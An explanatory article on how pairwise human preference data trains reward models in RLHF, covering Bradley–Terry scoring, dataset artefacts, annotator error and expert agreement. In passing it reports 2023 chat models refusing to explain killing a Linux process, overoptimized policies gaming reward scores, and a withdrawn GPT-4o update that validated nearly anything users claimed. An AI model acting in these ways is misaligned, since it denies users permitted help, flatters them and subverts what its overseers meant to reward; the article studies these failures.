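# Which qualities of a response pairwise human preference data can encode

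## How a choice between two responses becomes a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A pretrained model can predict the next word of almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use many thousands of these picks to fit a reward model, which gives any response a single number, and they train the language model to write responses that get high numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the usual reason for asking people to compare responses: they can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not easily write an ideal one, and for tone or politeness no single correct answer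 exists.

Each pick provides roughly one bit of information, but developers hope the score will reflect whether a response is true, soundly reasoned, safe, honest and helpful. How well it does so matters in practice because training now mixes preference data with automatic checks, such as running a program against its tests, and developers have to decide which qualities to leave to preferences. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, describes a stage in which each sample goes either to a verifier or to a reward model. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon trained on checkable mathematics and code early and left the preference reward for last, because they judged it the easiest to game.

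### From a prompt to a label

PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on responses from 21 language models. Liu and colleagues take one pair of responses from it, both to the question "Do you know who the south african president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, names Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions can change and the user should check recent sources.

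If the annotator picks GPT-4's answer, the reward model learns only from the resulting preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. GPT-4's answer is the accurate one, since Zuma left office in 2018. It is also longer, more cautious, more polite and written in full sentences. The pair doesn't record which of these qualities led the annotator to choose it.

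Some developers take the two responses in a pair from different models, and others sample one model twice and rely on chance to make the responses differ. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advises using responses from the model in training or its close relatives, because writing style differs between families of models. Developers also give annotators different rating scales. A common scale has five points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 40,000 pairs released by NVIDIA, has labels from −3 to 3, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025).

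Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the annotator preferred. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 team used preference strength in training, but the Llama 3 team stopped doing so after seeing diminishing gains.

"Chosen" therefore means only that the annotator preferred a response to the one it was paired with. If both models had named Zuma, the annotator could still have chosen one of the responses, perhaps rightly, because it was clearer or told the user to check the answer.

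### From labels to scores

Nearly all reward models of the standard kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, which for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

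loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Some values make this concrete.

| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

A pair adds a lot to the loss when the reward model's ranking contradicts the label, and almost nothing when the model already agrees with the label by a wide margin. The training step therefore pushes hard to correct rankings that contradict the label, even when the label is wrong.

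The margin between two scores measures how lopsided the choices are. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A over B, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. A grave error that few people notice will therefore produce a smaller margin than a small blemish that everybody notices, or a margin in the wrong direction.

The scores come from a slightly modified language model. Developers take a pretrained model, called the backbone, and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. That number is a weighted sum of the values in the backbone's internal summary of the prompt and response, which in a model such as LLaMA 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that if the backbone stays fixed, finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' summaries. In practice developers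 train the backbone too, so the summaries also change to make the labels easier to predict.

Each predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities. Adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change them either, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 9 therefore shows whether a response is good or bad only when compared with the scores of other responses to that prompt.

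Chang and colleagues scored existing datasets with an open reward model. In HelpSteer3, the chosen responses averaged 9.60 and the rejected ones 2.95, while in HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. HelpSteer3's rejected responses therefore outscored HH-RLHF's chosen ones on average, but the team warns against concluding that they are better. The team's own final run still depended on where zero fell, because it penalized long answers only when their raw reward was positive. Adding a constant to every score would have changed which answers were penalized without changing any prediction about what people prefer.

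### From scores to behaviour

The most direct use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

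average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form: multiply each response's original probability by exp(r/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often before training, and the reward model scores one of them 2 points higher. With τ = 1, the trained model will give the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, which is how often the reward model predicts annotators would choose it. With τ = 0.1, the odds of it giving that answer become about 485 million to one. A weak penalty therefore makes the model almost always give the higher-scoring answer, even though about one annotator in eight is predicted to prefer the other.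 This happens whatever feature produced the difference in score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model with the same loss, without a separate reward model. In place of a reward score, it uses how much more probable each response has become since the start of training.

### Three sources of what a dataset contains

*AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, divides them into instructions (the prompts), response pairs and annotations (the labels). It criticizes researchers for changing several of these at once, because a gain they credit to better labels may come from different prompts or better responses.

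The prompts set the range of situations. If no prompt asks for a proof, no label can concern one, however expert the annotators.

How responses are paired determines which differences between them the data can capture for a given prompt. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that NVIDIA's researchers generated extra pairs for their 82,000-pair reward dataset by having a strong model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and using the result as the rejected response. They used a strong model so that the pairs would not be too easy for the reward model to tell apart. Pairing can also introduce unintended differences. *RM-R1* (2025) found that in about 30% of a widely used dataset, Skywork Reward Preference 80K, every rejected response contained a stray formatting marker and no chosen response did. Those pairs were mostly mathematics and code, and a reward model could rank all of them correctly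 using the marker alone, without checking the working.

Preference labels can also come from checking responses against a known answer or a rule instead of from a person's impression. A developer can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one or, as Lambert describes, ask for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g" and use a few lines of code to check which response complied. These pairs have the same format as human comparisons and are used in the same loss. If a reward model learns correctness from them, that is little evidence about whether it could have learned correctness from human choices.

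### What it means to encode a quality

The claim that preference data encode factual accuracy could mean that the labels contain information about accuracy, because accuracy varies between the paired responses and correlates with the choices. An ideal analyst could then find that information in the dataset. The claim could also mean that the reward model learns to give the more accurate of two new responses a higher score because it is more accurate. Or it could mean that optimizing a language model for the score makes the language model more accurate.

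One of these claims can be true when another is false. In the Skywork case, the labels may all have been correct even though the marker was the easiest thing to learn. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares several public datasets, reports a non-negligible number of pairs in which an independent reward model scored the rejected response higher. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the label or the score is wrong.

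A reward model can learn a quality from preference data and still fail when a policy is optimized against it. Of the datasets that Chang and colleagues scored, HelpSteer3 had the largest average margin between chosen and rejected responses. But when they trained on its prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model could, on average, separate the dataset's own responses, but it could not reliably score what the policy wrote. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that picking the top scorer on a benchmark will not ensure a good language model after RLHF. In their experiments, performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different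 model families.

Liu and colleagues explain that accuracy on held-out pairs is an average over responses that people happened to compare. Training against the score pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high by mistake. As the policy changes, it also starts to produce responses that were rare or absent in the data, where nobody has measured the reward model's errors.

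Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality peaks and then falls. Lambert explains that it differs from overfitting because the policy really has become better at getting a high score, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score was the wrong target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that under best-of-N the reward they cared about followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model and α and β depend on factors such as the reward model's size and data. The curve rises until d = α/2β and then falls. In practice, detecting this peak requires some measure other than the score. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run behind the April 2025 GPT-4o update had looked good on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update within days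 because the model would validate nearly anything a user claimed.

### Five qualities and what each depends on

Factual accuracy depends on the state of the world, so the same words can be accurate one year and false another. For example, "Cyril Ramaphosa" is a correct answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?" only while he holds that office.

A conclusion is logically valid if it follows from its premises by rules of inference, whether or not the premises are true. For example, the argument "Every South African president has been a lawyer; Ramaphosa is president; so Ramaphosa is a lawyer" is valid even though its first premise is false. For code and mathematics, the rules are those of the programming language or the proof system.

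Safety depends on how likely a response is to cause harm and on a policy decision about which risks to accept. Some chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. Those refusals were mistakes because no harm was likely. But two careful developers might estimate the same risk for a question about dangerous chemicals and still disagree about what to allow, and no fact about the response alone makes one of them right.

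Whether a response is honest depends on what the model itself represents as true. If a model is asked who the president of South Africa is and answers "Zuma", the answer is wrong, but it is honest if the model internally represents Zuma as president. The same answer is dishonest if the model represents Ramaphosa as president but says "Zuma" because the user seems to expect it.

Usefulness depends on the user's goal and on what happens afterwards. A travel plan is useful if the trains run and the traveller wanted to go there, and code is useful if it still works after somebody changes it.

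Malik and colleagues had to account for some of these differences when they built their benchmark, because each test item needed a response known to be right. For factual accuracy, they asked two language models for independent verdicts and kept a response only if the two agreed. For mathematics, they took a majority vote over many solutions and then checked every item by hand. They wrote separate rubrics for different kinds of unsafe request. To measure usefulness in the full sense, they would have needed to see how the responses worked out for users. An annotator comparing two travel plans has the same difficulty, because they must choose one before anyone has taken either trip.

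## Which differences between responses a dataset can record

If both responses to the question about South Africa's president name Jacob Zuma, they are equally inaccurate, so the label can't depend on accuracy. An annotator who knew the right answer and judged only accuracy would have to choose at random.

The Bradley–Terry model makes this precise. Take a simple reward model whose score is a weighted sum of two features, accuracy and politeness. The margin for a pair is then

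w₁ × (difference in accuracy) + w₂ × (difference in politeness)

If the difference in accuracy is zero in every pair, the weight on accuracy, w₁, drops out of the loss, and a weight of 100 fits the labels as well as a weight of −100. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the more general result that comparisons can identify a model's parameters only along directions in which the compared responses differ. A reward model trained on pairs with no difference in accuracy may still score accurate responses higher, but this would be due to its backbone or to features that accompany accuracy, since the labels contain no information about whether raters prefer accuracy itself.

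### Pairs that share an error

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question about Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

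Free-form answers can be wrong in more ways, so these figures probably overstate how often two written responses contain the same error. But when both responses are wrong, even in different ways, the annotator has no correct answer to choose.

Taking the two responses from different model families does little to prevent them from sharing an error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false statement. When they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, the rate was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With another classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families. Mixing families did make the errors less correlated, but even models with independent errors are sometimes wrong together. If two models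 are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9% of questions. That rises to 16.6% with a correlation of 0.36, the average found within families, and to 14.5% with a correlation of 0.26, the average across families.

A developer who samples from a large pool of models can more often find a right answer to pair with a wrong one. In the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so a developer sampling from all of them could nearly always form such a pair. Doing this deliberately requires knowing which answers are correct. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for instance, kept only mathematics problems with at least one solution verified as correct and one verified as incorrect.

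Lee and colleagues then tested what happens when correctness doesn't separate the responses. From the same 3,500 problems they built four sets of pairs: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. DPO on any of the four improved an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The conventional set, correct over incorrect, did best, but only by 1.1 points over the worst. So a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the gain to differences in the quality of the reasoning. That explanation fits the reversed pairs less well, because one would expect the chosen solution in those to be the worse reasoned. Some of the gain may come from the training itself and have little to do with which responses were labeled as preferred.

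### Finding the differences in a dataset

These experiments start with a quality and check whether the responses differ on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead extract the differences from the data. They distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that varies between the two responses often enough for the labels to show whether annotators favor it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose. If half the pairs in a dataset contrast a formal response with a casual one, formality is a measurable preference even if annotators favor neither style.

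The method first uses a text embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the responses differ, but no single number in it has a readable meaning.

Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on these differences to get readable features. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that has to reconstruct its input from a short list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Because of this limit, each feature tends to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs. They allow 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair. A feature has a positive value if the first response shows more of it and a negative value if the second does. None of these steps uses the annotators' choices,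 so a developer could inspect the features before paying for labels.

Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A second model, given only the description, judges which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers discard descriptions whose judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 remain, and the mean correlation is only 0.33, so the descriptions are best treated as hypotheses to check against the data. Using 32 features is also a compromise, because on one dataset 128 features gave 72 distinct, describable differences instead of 24, but with much more repetition.

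The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The word-count term is there because annotators often favour longer answers, and without it any feature that goes along with length would look like a preference in its own right. The researchers convert β into the average change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival.

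### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Besides PRISM and HH-RLHF, these include LMArena, a public website where users vote between two anonymous models; Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset from Meta; and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, and the preference mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models.

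Predictions from the features were compared with those of a reward model trained on the same data, to see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture. The comparison used AUC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of "A wins" to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to a randomly chosen pair that A lost. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
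|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

On LMArena, a few describable features predict votes almost as well as a reward model with three billion parameters, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what the reward model picks up. The researchers suggest that some of this gap may come from information that depends on the prompt, such as whether a response answers the question correctly.

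Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. The method never used these explanations, so they also allow a check that doesn't rely on prediction. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active for the pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

### How sampling changes what annotators can prefer

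Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were given the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but Movva and colleagues found quite different features in the two datasets. In PRISM, responses differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages at all. For example, when asked about abortion, one response gives information and the other declines. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly uniform and responses differ in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice on mindset, or whether they are optimistic or critical.

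The likely cause is how each team obtained the responses. PRISM's team drew them independently from 21 models. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) asked a single model to write several responses at once that represented "diverse values".

They chose this approach after surveying 15,000 people in five countries. Participants' preferences varied widely between responses with secular and traditional values, and between responses that stressed self-expression and security. When answering in English, the 21 models tested mostly gave secular responses that stressed self-expression. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model's set of four responses included no traditional response, or none that stressed security, so someone who wanted such a response could not choose one.

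Zhang and colleagues then tested the effect of sampling by changing only the source of the responses. They kept PRISM's prompts and had a language model label every pair according to one chosen value, such as traditional over secular. With responses sampled from one model, or with PRISM's original responses from 21 models, fine-tuning barely moved the trained model towards the value, and its win rate against the untrained version was close to chance. When the responses came from one model with a sentence in its prompt asking for diverse values, the trained model won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The exact win rates are somewhat uncertain because the same imperfect judge provided the labels and scored the results, but it did so in all three conditions. The earlier failures therefore came from the responses available for comparison.

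### Which differences annotators reward

Annotators prefer direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting across the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed. In Community Alignment, answering directly raises a response's predicted chance of winning by 36 percentage points, and writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers it by 48. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text add 19 points.

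Most other preferences depend on the dataset. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Refusals and expressions of uncertainty also have large effects in some datasets. Even the preference for bullet points isn't universal. The researchers estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs.

These are all correlations, and they can mislead. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize environmental sustainability are 34 points less likely to win. The researchers' reading of the examples suggests that sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked, so the annotators may have been penalizing irrelevance. Indifference to the environment is a less plausible explanation, because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these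 pairs could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, even when a user asks about it.

The method also can't show whether annotators reward accuracy. Before the analysis, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They did so because correctness might dominate the choices on such prompts and because text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. Two biographies that differ only in a date of birth would have nearly identical embeddings, though one of them is wrong. So the absence of "is factually correct" from their lists of features is not evidence that annotators ignore facts.

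### Preferences written as principles

A language model that reads the responses directly might detect such an error. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses one to compress a preference dataset into a short list of written rules, called a constitution. The model reads each pair and its label and generates principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the principles that best reproduce the labels form the constitution. To test the constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and count how many of the original choices the model reproduces on unseen pairs.

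The hardest test used 648 human-labelled pairs with every label reversed, half for extracting principles and half for testing. The model agreed with 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one. On the original labels, a constitution brought no real improvement because the model already shared most of the annotators' preferences. A principle about accuracy, such as "select the truthful answer", can reproduce labels only to the extent that the model applying it can tell which answer is truthful.

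Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each of the two methods on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from the other method. The principles tended to be broader and missed the preference for formatting on LMArena. Because they are derived from the labels, they also can't reveal a difference that annotators could see but that didn't affect their choices.

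A written list of principles also leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Findeis co-wrote, compared two ways of applying the same principles, a language model's overall judgement and a majority vote among the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73% of choices.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to pick each option, regardless of which one people chose, and condensed the answers into named dimensions, rather than inferring reasons from choices alone. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, they showed participants what the model had inferred from each choice and let them correct it, which improved predictions of their later choices. For responses from language models, though, 15 such dimensions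 covered only about 6% of the variation in the embeddings, leaving most of the differences between responses unnamed.

### Differences that nobody intended

Some of that unnamed variation can predict the labels. The stray marker in the Skywork data was an accident, but an ordinary choice of response generators can have a similar effect. A cheap way to build preference data is to use two models from one family and always label the larger model's response as chosen. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out what this does to a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bold text. If the larger model uses it in a fraction p of its responses and the smaller model in a fraction q, then a rule that looks only at bold text, and guesses when the responses match, predicts the label with accuracy

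½ + ½ × |p − q|

If p is 80% and q is 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because each new pair has the same bias.

Responses from real generators can differ this much in length or formatting. When Qwen3-4B supplied the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs. For two Olmo 2 models, the lengths were about even, but a classifier given only the formatting of responses to grade-school mathematics problems distinguished chosen from rejected with an AUC of 0.83. For another pair of generators, the AUC was 1.00, which means the classifier separated them perfectly.

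Curci and colleagues found that models trained on data from a single pair of generators did consistently worse than models trained on the original dataset, which used many generators and a language model as judge. Lee and colleagues had earlier reported more encouraging results. In mathematics, pairs from two weak models worked about as well as verified pairs from a much stronger one, and a wider gap between the generators improved results on science and code. A wider gap also increased the difference in reasoning quality, as rated by a language model, but none of the five ratings covered formatting. The two findings are compatible if a wider gap increases both wanted and unwanted differences, and the balance depends on the models and the task.

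Curci and colleagues also drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. Average results improved for three of the four models they trained, but remained well below those from the judged dataset. With many generators, a response from the one that often uses bold text is sometimes the rejected one, so bold text becomes a weaker shortcut for predicting which response was chosen. A shortcut remains if the feature correlates with quality across the whole pool. For example, if stronger models generally write longer answers, the better response will usually be the longer one, however many models a developer samples.

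## What annotators can detect, and what expertise changes

When one response in a pair is accurate and the other isn't, the label reflects the difference only if the annotator notices it. An annotator who misses a wrong date in a biography still has to choose, and will go by tone, length or layout.

### A simple model of labelling

Suppose one response has a flaw and the other is sound. Let d be the probability that an annotator notices the flaw, and assume that anyone who notices it picks the sound response. An annotator who misses it goes by style, and picks the flawed response with probability s. The label is then right with probability

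d + (1 − d)(1 − s)

The second term is there because an annotator who misses the flaw may still happen to prefer the sound response's style. The total exceeds one half only if

d > (s − 0.5) / s

| s (chance that style favours the flawed response) | d needed for the label to be right more often than not | Chance of a right label if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0% | 65% |
| 0.6 | above 17% | 58% |
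| 0.7 | above 29% | 51% |
| 0.8 | above 38% | 44% |
| 0.9 | above 44% | 37% |

An annotator who notices 30% of flaws therefore gives useful labels when the flawed response is slightly more attractive (s = 0.6) and misleading ones when it is much more attractive (s = 0.8). Collecting more labels averages out the noise but not this bias. With 101 independent annotators, a majority vote picks the sound response about 95% of the time at s = 0.6 but only about 11% of the time at s = 0.8. As labels accumulate, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss approaches scoring the sound response 0.32 higher than the flawed one at s = 0.6 and 0.24 lower at s = 0.8.

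In a real dataset, s varies from pair to pair. Suppose style favours the flawed response in half the pairs (s = 0.8) and the sound one in the other half (s = 0.2), with d still at 0.3. Then 65% of the labels are right, and a reward model with one feature for accuracy and one for style would fit them with weights of about 0.8 and 1.0. It would reward accuracy but still score an attractive wrong answer above a plain right one. If the flawed response were more attractive in every pair, a model with no weight on accuracy could fit the labels equally well.

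### Why annotators miss flaws

Some annotators lack the knowledge to recognise a flaw. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Users Cannot See*, using replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. Raters judged whether each reply endorsed the poster's account of events, for instance by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Such a reply feels supportive but can reinforce a view that makes the distress worse. Of the replies in which two clinically trained raters both found endorsement, a majority of lay raters found it in only 60%. Lay raters also judged friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement.

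Those lay raters knew what to look for. Someone asked only which reply is better would probably notice endorsement less often, and might count it as a merit. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes how an annotator who doesn't understand the syntax of code may have to judge it by style, the same fallback as in the model above.

Competence also varies widely within a crowd. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which 4,048 crowdworkers had marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. Individual workers matched the reference label between 9% and 100% of the time. The paper's method estimates each annotator's reliability during training, using only the labels and the annotators' identities, and gives unreliable annotators less weight. It beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points on three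 classification datasets, but the training labels came only from the most and least reliable annotators, which favours such a method. The method also assumes that unreliable annotators guess at random. If most annotators miss the same flaw and share the same taste in style, they will agree, and the method could rate the few who noticed the flaw as unreliable.

The time annotators are given matters most when responses are slow to check. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which compares programs written by language models, gave its experts ten minutes per comparison. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts spent more than an hour on each comparison. If a response takes an hour to check and an annotator has only ten minutes, they have to judge the unchecked parts by appearance.

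Annotators can't detect other flaws without the right tools or sources. A program that crashes can look as tidy as one that runs, and an invented citation looks real until somebody searches for it. The experts in *BigCodeArena* had to run every program and try out the result. Many of their remaining disagreements were over pairs of programs that both worked but handled inputs or error messages differently. The experiment had no comparison group that only read the code, so it can't show how much running the programs helped.

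Finally, annotators may not be paying attention. *Play Favorites* (2025) mixed in responses deliberately damaged in simple ways, removed annotators who repeatedly missed the damage, and had others redo their work. Such checks catch annotators who don't read the responses, but not careful readers who lack the relevant knowledge.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants didn't report the swap in 91% of these trials. One participant had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment tests memory as well as attention, because participants could no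 longer see the two responses side by side. Their original choices were not very reliable either, agreeing with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

Wu also deliberately reversed some labels and trained reward models on the result. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Subtle flaws may therefore do a lot of damage, because the pairs that contain them often have small margins.

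The mistakes of unreliable annotators do not necessarily cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

If experts notice more flaws, their labels should differ from those of crowdworkers. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Their labels differed on 23.6%, which includes both these opposite choices and cases where only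 one group called a tie.

Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. The rate of opposite winners therefore depends heavily on how split votes are settled, ranging from 2.5% if every split counts as a tie to 29.8% under another rule. Jha considers 9.2% a floor, because pairs on which the members of each group agree with one another are probably easier than most.

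MultiPref has no gold labels, so these figures can't show which group was right. They may also understate what a specialist would add. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 189 MultiPref annotators came from the crowdwork platform Prolific, and that their expertise was determined by educational qualifications, such as a bachelor's or graduate degree.

Despite these differences, expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in the same order. Switching from one group to the other changed each model's win rate by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, while neighbouring models in the ranking were 0.8 to 11.1 points apart. The order stayed the same partly by luck, since the two models only 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that the same shifts would reorder at least two models 86% of the time in a ranking of ten, and almost always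 in a ranking of twenty. These estimates are based on shifts measured for only six models.

A ranking can also stay the same while the training labels change a great deal. Suppose experts and crowdworkers judge the same 100 pairs of responses from models A and B, and disagree on 20. In ten of those pairs the experts choose A's response and the crowdworkers choose B's, and in the other ten they choose the reverse. Each model's number of wins is then the same in both groups, so the ranking doesn't change. But if the crowdworkers chose the more polished response in all 20 pairs and the experts chose the more accurate one, all 20 crowd labels would push a reward model towards polish.

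Jha didn't train reward models on the two sets of labels, so their effect on training is still conjecture. The study tested three LLM judges, and all of them agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave similar results. Its creators and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners in 8.5% of comparisons, and the ranking of models again didn't change. However, that result comes from only 246 comparisons, also of six models.

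### How often experts agree

Studies of agreement usually report the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same answer, along with a figure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low even when raw agreement is high. If two annotators each answer "yes" 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of cases by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only about 0.05.

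Experts have been asked to do different tasks in different studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual comments from reviews of research papers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) is closer to ordinary preference data, since three experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether analyses of human rights cases included particular steps of legal reasoning.

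| Question | Source | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the clinical answer correct? | *German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| Which program is better, after running both? | *BigCodeArena* | 83.2% | 0.67 |
| Is the review comment correct? | *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is the review comment? | *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 59.9% | 0.31 |
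| Which research report is better? | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Is the legal step present? | *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | 97% | 0.14 |

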